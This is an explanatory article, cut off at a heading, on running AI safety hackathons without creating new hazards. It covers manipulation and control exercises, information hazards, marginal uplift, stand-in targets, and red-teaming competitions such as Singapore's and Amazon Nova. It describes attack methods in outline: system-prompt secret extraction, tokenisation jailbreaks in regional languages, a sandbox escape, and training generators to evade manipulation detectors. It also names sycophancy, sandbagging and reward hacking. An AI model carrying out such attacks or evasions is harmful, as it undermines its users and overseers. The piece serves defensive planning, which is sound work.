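# Dual-use knowledge in AI safety hackathons: running manipulation and control exercises without creating new hazards

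## What AI safety hackathons do and where the danger lies

An AI safety hackathon is a research competition, usually a weekend long, in which small teams build something that should make AI systems safer or easier to test. Anyone can sign up. Each team submits a short write-up with any accompanying code and data, judges score the entries, the best teams win modest prizes, and the organiser publishes the projects. The format comes from software hackathons, where programmers meet for a few days to build a working prototype. AI safety hackathons keep the short deadline, but teams generally produce research instead of a prototype.

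Some of that research is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to protect others or to harm them. A team testing a detector for manipulative chatbots needs a manipulative chatbot to try it on, and a team testing a safeguard has to attack it. Security researchers call the attackers in such a test the red team and the defenders the blue team. At a hackathon, the same three or four people may play both roles over a weekend. Ideally they work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems, data and people.

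Apart Research, a remote-first organisation that finds and trains AI safety researchers, reports that by November 2025 it had run 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports. On a more recent page for its local groups, it gives totals of over 6,000 participants and 55 events. Apart picks promising teams based on what they produced in 48 hours, takes them into a programme of four to six weeks, and then takes a smaller number into a fellowship of four to six months. It puts project work ahead of prior credentials and deliberately appeals to experienced people from science and engineering, whether or not they are new to AI safety. It finds these people by making entry easy, so restricting entry for safety would defeat part of the event's purpose.

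Hackathons move quickly. At a 2024 hackathon on the risks of AI to society, Apart Research scheduled an introduction and an expert talk for Friday evening, and teams started work at 8:30 p.m. Central European Time. Submissions closed at 4 a.m. on Monday, judging began immediately, and the awards followed on Wednesday. Teams had about 55 hours, including sleep, to choose a question, build something, test it, write it up, and do any thinking about who might misuse the result.

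### The manipulation hackathon of January 2026

Apart's AI Manipulation Hackathon ran from 9 to 11 January 2026. It focused on manipulation exercises, in which participants build, measure or counter an AI system's power to deceive, pressure or covertly influence people. The event drew over 500 participants and 70 projects across 26 countries, according to *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a later event.

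The first of those numbers may well count everyone who registered, including people who never submitted anything. Apart was already promising "500+ builders" in its invitation to the *Opening Keynote*, a video talk by David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies how conversational AI changes people's beliefs. The count of seventy projects is a firmer measure of what the weekend produced.

Participants could work alone, join a remote team or go to a local site. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Manipulation Hackathon* page lists 23 attendees and offered a room in a coworking space and a list of project ideas. The *AI Manipulation Hackathon* page of the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists 12. Participants there needed no experience of manipulation research and were promised mentors and starter templates. A local host can supervise groups this small, but most of the work took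 place where no organiser was present.

The event had four tracks:

- **Measurement and evaluation.** Teams designed benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score) and methods for detecting deception, and asked whether laboratory results match behaviour in real use.
- **Real-world analysis.** Teams studied records of AI systems in use, such as chat logs, social media interactions and customer service transcripts, or built tools to monitor for manipulation.
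- **Mitigations.** Teams made prototype countermeasures, including tools to help users notice or resist manipulation, and wrote governance proposals.
- **Open track.** Teams explored how manipulation arises among several AI systems or during training, worked on theory, or examined the dual-use problem itself.

The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance defined "manipulation" broadly for entrants. The term included sycophancy (an AI system gives users the answer they want instead of the true one), strategic deception about a system's abilities or aims, and persuasion that bypasses rational decision-making. It also included dark patterns (interface designs that steer users' decisions), sandbagging (a system hides its abilities during a test), and reward hacking (a system exploits a loophole in its objective). This breadth matters for safety because, while a team can study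 sandbagging or reward hacking with a model and a set of test questions, persuasion and dark patterns work on people, so someone will eventually want to test them on people.

The top teams shared $2,000. Apart invited promising teams to continue in its fellowship and guaranteed them a place at a workshop that AIMII (AI, Manipulation, & Information Integrity) held at UNESCO House in Paris on 26 February, just over six weeks after the hackathon. The winning and promising projects were to go online for anyone to read.

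### Control exercises

In a control exercise, one side tests the safeguards on an AI system that everyone assumes is untrustworthy, and the other side improves them. The aim is to find out whether people could control such a system even if it worked against them. The listing for *AI Control Hackathon 2026* describes a remote event of this kind on 20–22 March 2026, which again required no prior experience in AI safety. A participant's account, *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, came out of another Apart weekend on 24–26 July.

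### Three neighbouring formats

Hackathons share people and vocabulary with three other kinds of event, but the rules that keep one kind safe do not always work for another.

A capture-the-flag contest is a security competition in which players solve technical puzzles to retrieve a hidden "flag" that proves they succeeded. According to Better Internet for Kids, a European Union information service, the format began at the DEF CON security conference in 1996 and takes its name from the outdoor game. In the most common version, the organisers write challenges for the event.

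A red-teaming arena is a platform where members of the public attack AI models for rankings and prizes, under the operator's rules. The company Gray Swan runs one with a live leaderboard and regular new challenges.

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty for safety problems on 25 March, alongside its existing programme for conventional security flaws.

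Four features separate these formats.

| | Hackathon | Capture-the-flag contest | Red-teaming arena | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Anyone who signs up | Players who meet the host's eligibility rules | Adults outside a few barred countries | Researchers who apply; only vetted ones for the most sensitive topics |
| What participants attack | Whatever the team chooses, if anything | Puzzles written for the contest | Real AI models, inside the operator's interface | The company's live products |
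| Who holds the logs | Mostly the team | The host | The operator, who may share them with partners | The company |
| Who owns and publishes the result | The team makes it; the organiser publishes it openly | The host owns the puzzles; players often write up solutions | The entrant licenses it to the operator, who can publish or withhold it | The company fixes the flaw and sets the terms of disclosure |

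Entry rules exist partly for fairness and partly for legal reasons. MITRE's *2026 eCTF Participant Agreement* (2025), which covers a capture-the-flag contest run by the American non-profit, requires prize winners to supply personal details, and school details where applicable, to prove eligibility. Gray Swan admits only adults, allows one registration per person, and bars participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. These rules don't test whether an entrant is trustworthy, and Gray Swan is trying to open its contests to more people. Its *Latest News* page, in an item dated 20 October 2026, announces a redesigned arena with a $300,000 challenge for people of all backgrounds.

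OpenAI's bug bounties restrict entry more tightly when the subject is more dangerous. Its public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its own restrictions, and the company handles some of them in private campaigns. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned its campaign on biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the April version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), that agreement covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. A weekend hackathon could hardly work on these terms, because people enter partly to have something public to show.

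How much a test can affect bystanders depends on its target. A puzzle written for a contest has no users. An arena offers real models, but in staged situations on the operator's own platform. In a bug bounty, the product is live and connected to other companies' services, so OpenAI requires some tests to respect third parties' terms of service. Hackathon teams choose their own targets within a track, so the organiser may not learn what a team attacked until the submission arrives.

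Logs deserve more attention than they get. When all attempts pass through one platform, the operator can see a dangerous discovery before the participant tells anyone, and can study it afterwards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes such an arrangement in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people attacked 13 AI models in an arena hosted by Gray Swan. CAISI then analysed the results with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and it will receive data from the competition, including the strategies that participants submitted. By contrast, a hackathon organiser usually gets a write-up, some code and perhaps a dataset, while any record of what the team tried and abandoned stays on the team's own machines.

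Ownership follows a similar pattern. An arena entrant keeps any copyright but grants Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share the entry for any purpose, and may not discuss a jailbreak until the company has awarded all the prizes for that challenge. Gray Swan claims in its sales material that it draws on attacks from more than 23,000 people and that most of these attacks remain unpublished, which is consistent with its terms. Players in capture-the-flag contests commonly explain their solutions afterwards, and *CTF Events* (2021), a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers these write-ups and data sharing under separate headings. Solutions to invented puzzles rarely help anyone attack a real system, but a hackathon project may involve a model that millions of people use.

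### Harm during the event and harm after it

Two different things can go wrong. The exercise can hurt somebody while it runs, or its product can help somebody do harm later.

Here is an invented example of harm during an event. A team builds a chatbot that pressures people into paying for a subscription, and wants to see whether the pressure works. On Saturday afternoon, one member posts the link in a student forum without mentioning the experiment. A student who is already in debt talks to the chatbot for an hour and pays. The team deletes everything on Sunday, but the student spends the next week in distress.

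In an invented example of harm after an event, another team wants to train a detector for fraudulent messages to elderly bank customers. Without contacting any member of the public, it generates several thousand such messages in a sandbox and ranks them by how well they persuade simulated customers. The detector works well, and the team wins a prize and publishes the dataset with the code. Four months later, a fraudster downloads the dataset and starts sending the highest-ranked messages to real customers.

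The first harm falls on people the exercise reaches directly: participants, unwitting users, or the owners of a system that an experiment strays into. Organisers can prevent much of it with a sandbox, consent and someone with the authority to stop the work. The second harm falls on strangers, when no organiser is watching. The second team followed every rule that would have protected the student, but none of those rules covered its upload. This harm is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Its size depends on marginal uplift, which here means how much more likely the fraudster is to succeed with the dataset than with what was already available.

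In a funding request from about 2023, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, Apart Research listed hazardous research among the ways its hackathons could fail. It explained that it marks and retracts unsafe projects and talks to the teams about how to proceed. By then it had met two "major cases" among 168 submitted projects, or roughly one in 84. The request does not explain what made a case major or whether anyone misused the work, and the count includes only cases that Apart noticed. Still, it suggests that dangerous projects are rare but will recur in a large enough programme. Apart warned in 2024 that projects "might pose a risk if disseminated irresponsibly". By April 2026, its plan for a biosecurity hackathon included a review of submissions for information hazards before release, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe. The judges at that event scored projects on novelty,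 impact, rigour and clarity, but not on whether teams had made their results harder to misuse.

Reducing one of the two dangers doesn't always reduce the other. Suppose the team with the subscription chatbot replaces the students with simulated users. Nobody gets hurt that weekend, but the team now has an automatic way to score manipulative messages. It can run all night at little cost, and anyone with a copy could use it to make the messages more effective.

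## What makes a hackathon result hazardous

Almost anything built at a safety hackathon could help somebody do harm, so organisers can't use the label "dual-use" to decide which projects to worry about. They need to identify the few results that would change what an attacker can do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) applies to true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition fits manipulation research even when the dangerous output consists of lies. The fraudulent messages in a team's dataset are false, but the ranking of which ones work best is true, and a fraudster would struggle to produce that ranking.

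Bostrom listed many types of hazard, and four of them cover most of what hackathon teams make. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the blueprint of a weapon or, at a hackathon, a ranked set of scam messages. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Bostrom pointed out that such an idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that just showing something is possible can help others repeat it. If a team reports that a certain kind of emotional appeal gets past a safeguard, the idea stays in the write-up even after the team deletes every example.

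An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the most potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders concentrate on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. Hackathons deliberately concentrate attention when judges rank the projects and the organiser lists the winners first.

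A template hazard is the risk created by an example that others copy. Bostrom's examples are bad role models and business methods that a rival firm can imitate. The closest equivalent at a hackathon is a tidy code repository, which later teams reuse along with its makers' good or bad safety habits.

Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An organiser who retracts an unsafe project, as Apart does, may also draw attention to it. Corey Wood compiled notes on information hazards for Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future. Wood thought a backlash unlikely if someone controls the information from the start, because people then see no censorship to resent. This is a practical reason to review submissions before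 they go online.

### Marginal uplift

Bostrom's types describe how information can do harm, but he did not try to estimate how much. For a single artefact, the most useful quantity is its marginal uplift, which is a simple subtraction:

U = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds with the artefact, and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds without it. A fraudster without the artefact still has search engines, old scam scripts and an ordinary chatbot, so p₀ has to account for all of them.

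Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recipients fall for messages from an ordinary chatbot, and 26 fall for messages from a team's published dataset. The uplift is 0.6 percentage points, though researchers often report the ratio instead, which here is 1.3. Quoting only the 26 blames the dataset for 20 victims the fraudster would have fooled anyway. But even a small uplift can matter, since over 100,000 messages it produces 600 additional victims.

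The dataset may also lead to more attempts, because it saves work or makes the crime look easy. If N₀ is the number of attempts without the artefact and N₁ the number with it, then

additional successes = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

If the fraudster sends 150,000 messages instead of 100,000, the better wording adds 600 victims and the larger mailing adds another 1,300. A reviewer who looks only at the success rate would miss more than two-thirds of the increase.

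Two tests from *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, help keep estimates of uplift accurate. The essay criticized the evidence that AI policy papers had offered on bioweapons and open-source language models. Its "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere. Its "blocker principle" requires evidence that missing information is what stops people from causing harm. If information accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, supplying it makes the task barely easier.

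1a3orn was writing about biology, but both tests also apply to manipulation. If a fraudster already writes convincing messages and lacks only a bank account that can receive stolen money, a better dataset barely helps him. But someone who has the working text of an attack on a chatbot needs almost nothing else.

### Questions for a reviewer

Nobody can calculate p₁ and p₀ for seventy projects on a Monday morning. A reviewer can, however, ask six questions that bear on them.

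- Is it new? If an equivalent is already public, p₀ is higher and the uplift smaller. The reviewer should look for the equivalent and check who actually knows of it. The notes that Nonlinear published warn experts against assuming that what they know, or what anyone could technically look up, is widely known in practice.
- Is it specific enough to use? Finished code usually raises p₁ more than a general finding does. There are exceptions: in some cases the insight is the hard part, and an attacker can work out the rest.
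- Does it work outside the test? Messages that persuade simulated customers may fail on real ones. An attack may not transfer, meaning that it may fail on every model except the one it was developed against. If the team hasn't checked, the answer is "unknown", which is different from "no".
- Does it scale? A program that runs all night permits far more attempts than a trick that takes a skilled person an hour of conversation.
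- Can the flaw be fixed? This determines how long the uplift lasts. A company can repair its chatbot, but nobody can issue a repair for people's weakness for flattery. Publication can't be undone either, so a doubtful case is a reason to wait.
- Who lacked it before? A skilled attacker may gain nothing from an artefact that transforms what an amateur can do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes a similar point about bioterrorism, where the danger depends on whom AI tools help most.

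An attack that fails outside the test offers little uplift, however new and specific it is, so it would be a mistake to score a result by adding up a point for each worrying answer.

### Four invented submissions

A hackathon might receive projects from four teams. The first has written 300 questions in which a user states a mistaken opinion, and it measures sycophancy by counting how often a model agrees. The second has fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on the conversations that changed most simulated users' minds, and wants to upload the result. The third has found text that makes one company's chatbot ignore its restrictions. The fourth has built a detector that scores each message for manipulation.

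| | Sycophancy benchmark | Persuasion-tuned model | Working attack string | Manipulation detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | Barely; similar tests are public | Partly; ordinary models can already persuade | Yes, until someone else finds it | Partly; other detectors exist |
| Is it specific enough to use? | Yes, as a test | Yes; it runs as downloaded | Yes; anyone can paste it | Yes; it returns a score |
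| Does it work outside the test? | Probably | Unknown; only simulated users have tried it | On one chatbot; transfer is unknown | Unknown for new kinds of message |
| Does it scale? | Yes, but it produces no attacks | Yes | Yes, until the company blocks it | Yes |
| Can the flaw be fixed? | Yes; developers can retrain their models | No; people remain persuadable and copies remain online | Yes, by the company | Partly; the team can improve it, but old copies remain |
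| Who lacked it before? | Almost nobody | People who can't train a model | People who can't devise an attack | People who can't build a detector |

The benchmark can go online with few precautions. Someone might use it in reverse, to make a companion chatbot more flattering, but a company that wants flattery can already get it by rewarding the answers that users like.

The attack string probably offers the largest immediate uplift of the four. It is the easiest to handle, because one company can fix the problem and the team can wait to publish until it has. If the write-up explains a more general weakness, the reviewer has to consider other companies' models too.

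The persuasion-tuned model is the hardest case. Nobody knows whether it works on people, and finding out would require testing it on them. But the reviewer can ask how often the simulated users give in to the original model when it is simply instructed to be persuasive, a comparison the team should have made anyway. If the two models do equally well, the further training has added little danger and the project has little to report. The project is more interesting, and uploading the model more worrying, if the tuned model does much better. A reviewer who is still unsure can accept the write-up and hold back the model.

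### Defences that help attackers

The detector could be misused too, although it is meant to protect people and looks like the safest of the four. Developers commonly train a chatbot by adjusting it to get better scores from a reward model, a second model that rates its answers. Someone could use the detector's scores in reverse, training a text generator to write messages that the detector passes as harmless.

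To build a good manipulator, the attacker needs a second score that measures whether the messages persuade, because a polite note about the weather also gets past the detector. At a manipulation hackathon, another team may well have built a way to measure this, such as a set of simulated customers, and the organiser may publish both projects on the same page. A reviewer who considers each submission separately would overlook the combination. However, a generator trained against one detector may still fail against another, so a bank that keeps a second detector private has some protection left.

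The argument extends well beyond detectors. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that alignment methods, the techniques that make AI systems follow human intentions, will serve anyone who gets to choose the intentions. A method that stops a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They trace this possibility through three stages of a model's life:

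- Before training, a developer can filter the data. This requires enormous resources but has the deepest effect, because the model never learns what the developer removed.
- After the initial training, a developer can reward preferred answers or train the model to follow written guidelines. The effects persist, although others can sometimes undo them.
- While the model is in use, an operator can add hidden instructions or block answers with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. This is cheap, quick and comparatively shallow.

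Some of Ball and Hackemann's evidence is uncomfortably close to ordinary safety work. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Apart from the subject matter, these are a safety benchmark and a refusal dataset, and a hackathon team could build either in a weekend. Ball and Hackemann also cite journalists who watched a Chinese model write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Their examples also include private companies. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, for instance, shifted towards his political views, apparently after changes to its hidden instructions.

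Every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, so Ball and Hackemann define misuse more narrowly, as use that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. Under this definition, a bank can run a fraud filter that customers know about, but secretly retraining it to catch complaints about the bank is misuse.

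Ball and Hackemann make a good case that censors can use alignment methods and already use some of them. They give much less evidence that new alignment research makes censors more effective. Several of their cases involve simple tools, such as keyword lists, lists of forbidden questions and edited instructions. They reason that a more accurate classifier would also censor more accurately, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. They worry most about misuse by governments and the companies that train large models, which already have engineers, computers and control over the models. A weekend project would add little to what these groups can do, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can also ban a model outright.

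The argument is stronger for smaller censors. Ball and Hackemann themselves judge that controls on a model in use need only low to moderate expertise and sometimes almost no computing power. A ready-made detector could therefore help a local authority or company that wants to silence critics but has no machine-learning staff. When reviewers consider who lacked a tool before, they should include these users as well as fraudsters.

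Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They propose standard benchmarks for political bias and suppressed information, so that outsiders can check what a model hides. Such a benchmark would help users, but a censor could also run it to find topics that its filter had missed.

### Trying to measure uplift

One hackathon tried to find out whether AI could help people acquire a biological weapon, and the dispute that followed shows how difficult uplift is to measure. The organisers described the event in Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a company releases them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

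Seventeen people took part, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in biology. They pretended to be terrorists seeking a dangerous virus and stated their intentions openly. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released: the "Base" version, with its safeguards, and a "Spicy" version that others had trained to ignore them. Participants could also search the web. The organisers had privately listed the key information a real attacker would need, and they checked the chat logs against that list.

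The Base model refused nearly all openly malicious requests, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to answer. Within one to three hours, no participant had gathered everything on any route through the checklist, though one came very close. All but one found the Spicy model much more helpful than the Base model. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of removing the safeguards at about $200, against several million dollars to train the original model. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were.

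Critics objected that the experiment had no comparison group with internet access alone. Every participant had both models and the web, so the study could not show what they would have found without a model, and it therefore had no p₀. It compared a model with safeguards to one without, which answers a different question. *Propaganda or Science* dismissed the paper as "more advocacy than science".

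When participants missed information on the checklist, the organisers questioned the Spicy model themselves and found that it could supply the answer if asked correctly. They also reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided that the user recognised and ignored its errors. A novice may not know enough to ask the right questions or spot the errors.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, even if it is available elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy and feasible. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns both the number of attempts and their success rate, and the hackathon measured neither.

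In online discussions after publication, one author agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered and rejected one. The author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but defended the warning about future models. The concession is fair, and it leaves the paper's main conclusion resting on a forecast about AI progress that the hackathon illustrates but does not test.

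A later trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants carried out real laboratory tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

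Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The models may still have helped, because so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.24 and 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

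Other results pointed to a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, but with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

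The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case, and note that users will probably get better at using AI. Over the eight weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did. If would-be attackers overestimate AI as the internet group did, AI could increase the number of attempts even where it does little to raise the success rate.

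A hackathon can't run a trial like this. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% requires roughly 430 people in each group, far more in total than the manipulation hackathon of January 2026 attracted. A team can at least include a comparison condition and count partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did. Their reassuring headline result may not apply to a digital artefact, though, because their novices had to turn advice into skilled manual work, and most of them failed, whereas someone who downloads a working attack string only has to paste it.

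## Choosing tasks and targets that can be attacked without harm

Organisers have the most control over hazards before the event, when they choose the tasks. A well-chosen task may mean that nobody needs to write a dangerous attack string, whereas reviewers of submissions can only hold one back after a team already has it.

### Stand-in targets

A stand-in target is a harmless substitute for the thing an attacker would want. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its customer-service chatbot would reveal someone's account number. The organiser builds a copy of the chatbot, puts an invented account number in its hidden instructions, tells it to keep the number private, and asks participants to get the chatbot to reveal it.

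The language model can't check whether the invented account number is real. It receives the number as text, just as it would a real one, so the exercise tests the same weakness. If a participant extracts the number, the bank learns that its chatbot doesn't reliably protect confidential information, and the participant can't use the number to access any account.

The dummy number doesn't make the method harmless, though, because whatever the participant typed may also work on the bank's real chatbot.

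A stand-in target can be a secret or, if the system under test can act, a forbidden action with no real effect, such as a payment from an invented account.

### The Singapore challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) built a competition around stand-ins. The *Challenge Report* (2026) describes the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which brought experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to the city on 19–21 January 2026. They included linguists and sociologists as well as AI and cybersecurity specialists. A partner institute in each country nominated five people, which would make 70, but IMDA puts the total at over 80.

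Participants had three hours to attack seven simulated applications in English, and the same seven in a language from their region. The applications included a simple chatbot, a coding assistant, an invoice processor and an assistant that ran a vending machine. Each contained a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag contest.

| Feature | Risk it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated applications | Real customers lose data or money | The method may work on a real application |
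| Invented flags | A leaked secret gives someone access | The method, again |
| Entry by invitation | Strangers learn to attack AI systems and disappear | An institute may misjudge a nominee |
| A different flag for each person | One participant submits another's answer | People can still share methods |
| A briefing on forbidden methods | Someone overloads the platform or guesses flags by trial and error | Participants have to obey |
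| A short session in one room | Attacks continue where no organiser is watching | People take home what they learned |

The unique flags mainly protected the scores. The briefing did more for safety by ruling out brute force (trying huge numbers of guesses) and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working). These limits mattered because even an application with invented data runs on real computers. In one challenge, a successful attack reached files outside the compartment meant to confine the participant's code, so a stand-in also needs to be isolated from other networks.

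The dummies revealed weaknesses that matter outside the competition. One family of attacks, which exploits how a model splits text into small pieces, succeeded in 21.59% of attempts in English and an average of 52.54% in the regional languages. A company that tested its safeguards only in English would therefore have false confidence in its Khmer or Burmese service. Attacks that relied on social conventions, however, succeeded more often in English.

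A dummy secret can also influence the result. Participants put the same question to the same application twice, changing only the dummy, and the application kept the first dummy private but revealed the second. IMDA suspects that the second dummy's unfamiliar string of characters confused the model. However, IMDA also found that identical prompts could produce different results from one attempt to the next, so a single pair of attempts can't separate the effect of the dummy from chance. Organisers can deal with both problems by making the dummy resemble the real secret and repeating each attack with several dummies.

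### Tasks that organisers rule out

Some tasks have no good stand-in. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for DNA from dangerous organisms. To test that software, a team might disguise a dangerous sequence and see whether it gets through. But the disguise only matters if the altered sequence would still work biologically, and the team can't find that out without making something dangerous.

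In *Ideas for AI x bio hackathon projects*, a developer of one such screening tool at IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, described receiving reports of disguised sequences that weren't very useful because nobody knew whether the sequences were functional. The developer warned that a team could easily spend the whole weekend on a system for disguising sequences and create more risk than it removed. The developer suggested safer projects, such as checking that a customer belongs to the institution named on an order, or keeping records on benchtop synthesizers, the laboratory machines that print DNA.

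The post was advice for the AI and biosecurity hackathon of April 2026. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that the organisers had already rejected proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. They kept four tracks: DNA screening, early warning of pandemics, AI tools for biosecurity work, and the security of benchtop synthesizers.

They don't explain the exclusion, and AI safety events routinely ask people to attack safeguards. A principle that would justify treating the two differently has two conditions. An open event can set an attack task if

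- the organiser can recognise success without anyone making something dangerous, and
- the method, if it got out, would not allow severe harm before somebody could fix the flaw.

Extracting an invented account number meets both conditions, but disguising a dangerous DNA sequence meets neither. The second condition is especially hard to meet because many screening tools may share the same flaw, so one successful disguise might get past several companies at once. In CyberBio26's *Program*, the schedule of a workshop on biology and cybersecurity, Tessa Alexanian, Jake Beal and Rassin Lababidi note that the weaknesses people most often study in these tools tend to be correlated.

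The principle applies to both biology and AI. If a safeguard is what stops a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking it also fails the second condition unless the company can repair it quickly. This is a reason for OpenAI to vet applicants to its biological bug bounty but handle ordinary safety flaws through a public programme.

When organizers exclude a task, defenders lose a weekend of help from hundreds of people, and attackers may find the weakness anyway. But specialists can still do the work elsewhere. Alexanian et al. describe a consortium that has already coordinated responses to several studies of potential flaws in screening tools, including one led by Microsoft. The tool developer at IBBIS asked any hackathon team that found a way to disguise sequences to tell this consortium before telling the public.

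A benchmark that measures how well screening tools detect disguised orders is a harder case. A team could build one by taking disguises that specialists have already published and applying them to harmless sequences that a test copy of the software treats as forbidden. Anyone can see whether the software catches the sequences, and the team creates no new disguises. This version passes, although the team should still be careful about publishing which disguise works best against which tool. BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, written by a co-organiser of the hackathon, makes the similar point that benchmarks of AI models' dangerous biological knowledge could show a malicious user which model to choose.

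A team that invents new disguises and ranks them by how often they get through has built an attack, whatever it calls the project. An organiser couldn't tell this from the title, but a half-page plan on the first evening would show it while the team could still change direction.

Some winning projects at the April event came close to this line. CyberBio26 lists SplitScreen, which benchmarked the detection of disguised orders, and Capiti, which used AI-designed proteins to bypass existing screens and then built a defence. Capiti's first step looks much like a stress test. The organisers may have meant a narrower exclusion, since "biosafety" usually refers to preventing laboratory accidents and "biosecurity" to preventing deliberate misuse. Either way, dropping a track doesn't keep its subject out of the other tracks, where teams choose their own projects. An exclusion has to be in the rules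 for every track, with the hazard review to catch projects that slip through.

### A closed tournament

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more tightly controlled event. Amazon selected and funded ten university teams. Five built AI coding assistants meant to resist attacks, and the other five built programs that automatically tried to make those assistants write insecure code or help with a cyberattack.

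Every attacker faced every defender, making 25 match-ups. Each match-up had 200 conversations of up to five prompts and five replies, so a full tournament produced 5,000 conversations. Amazon held three tournaments between January 2025 and the final, which four attackers and four defenders reached.

Amazon's earlier university competitions had let Alexa users talk to students' chatbots through the voice assistant. This time the company kept the public out because a team's bot might have given someone an unsafe answer. The attacking programs took the role of users instead.

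The defenders all started from a model that Amazon had built for the competition. Attackers could prompt it through the defenders' systems but never received its weights. Sahai and colleagues explain that attackers would quickly have identified a publicly available model and studied it directly. The custom model also limited the harm from a leak, since an attack that depended on its peculiarities would not work on public products.

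For malware, the tournament had a panel of three cybersecurity experts judge the intent behind the attacker's request. If the request was clearly malicious and the assistant replied with any code, the attacker won, whether or not the code could do damage. Nobody had to test whether the code worked, and the teams gained nothing by perfecting it. This made the scoring somewhat less accurate, because harmless code written in reply to a malicious request counted as a failure.

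Open events work with far less money and far less information about who is taking part. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* (2025) offered ten teams $250,000 each in sponsorship for the second edition of its challenge, not counting prizes. A team quoted in Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* said its proposal was chosen from hundreds. Kamil's *AIxBio Hackathon*, an invitation to a biosecurity event written on behalf of Apart Research, offered $4,000 in prizes in total and told readers they needed no prior biosecurity experience. More than 550 people signed up and produced over 85 projects.

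In the closed tournament, the organiser knew every entrant and recorded every conversation between the bots. A university also risked its reputation if a student misused the work. The open hackathon got more than eight times as many projects, including some from people a selection committee would have turned away.

Amazon restricted entry to its competition, but all the teams in the first edition published papers about their methods. CIIRC CTU (2026), the Czech institute behind one of the competing teams, reports that all teams in the second edition will do the same. Selecting entrants limits who develops attacks within the competition, but someone still has to decide what can be published.

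A hackathon with little money can copy parts of the design by hosting the target on its own server, keeping the weights there, and recording the attempts. It can also leave most tracks open to everyone and ask for names and references only in the track with the most dangerous task.

### Realism and reusable attacks

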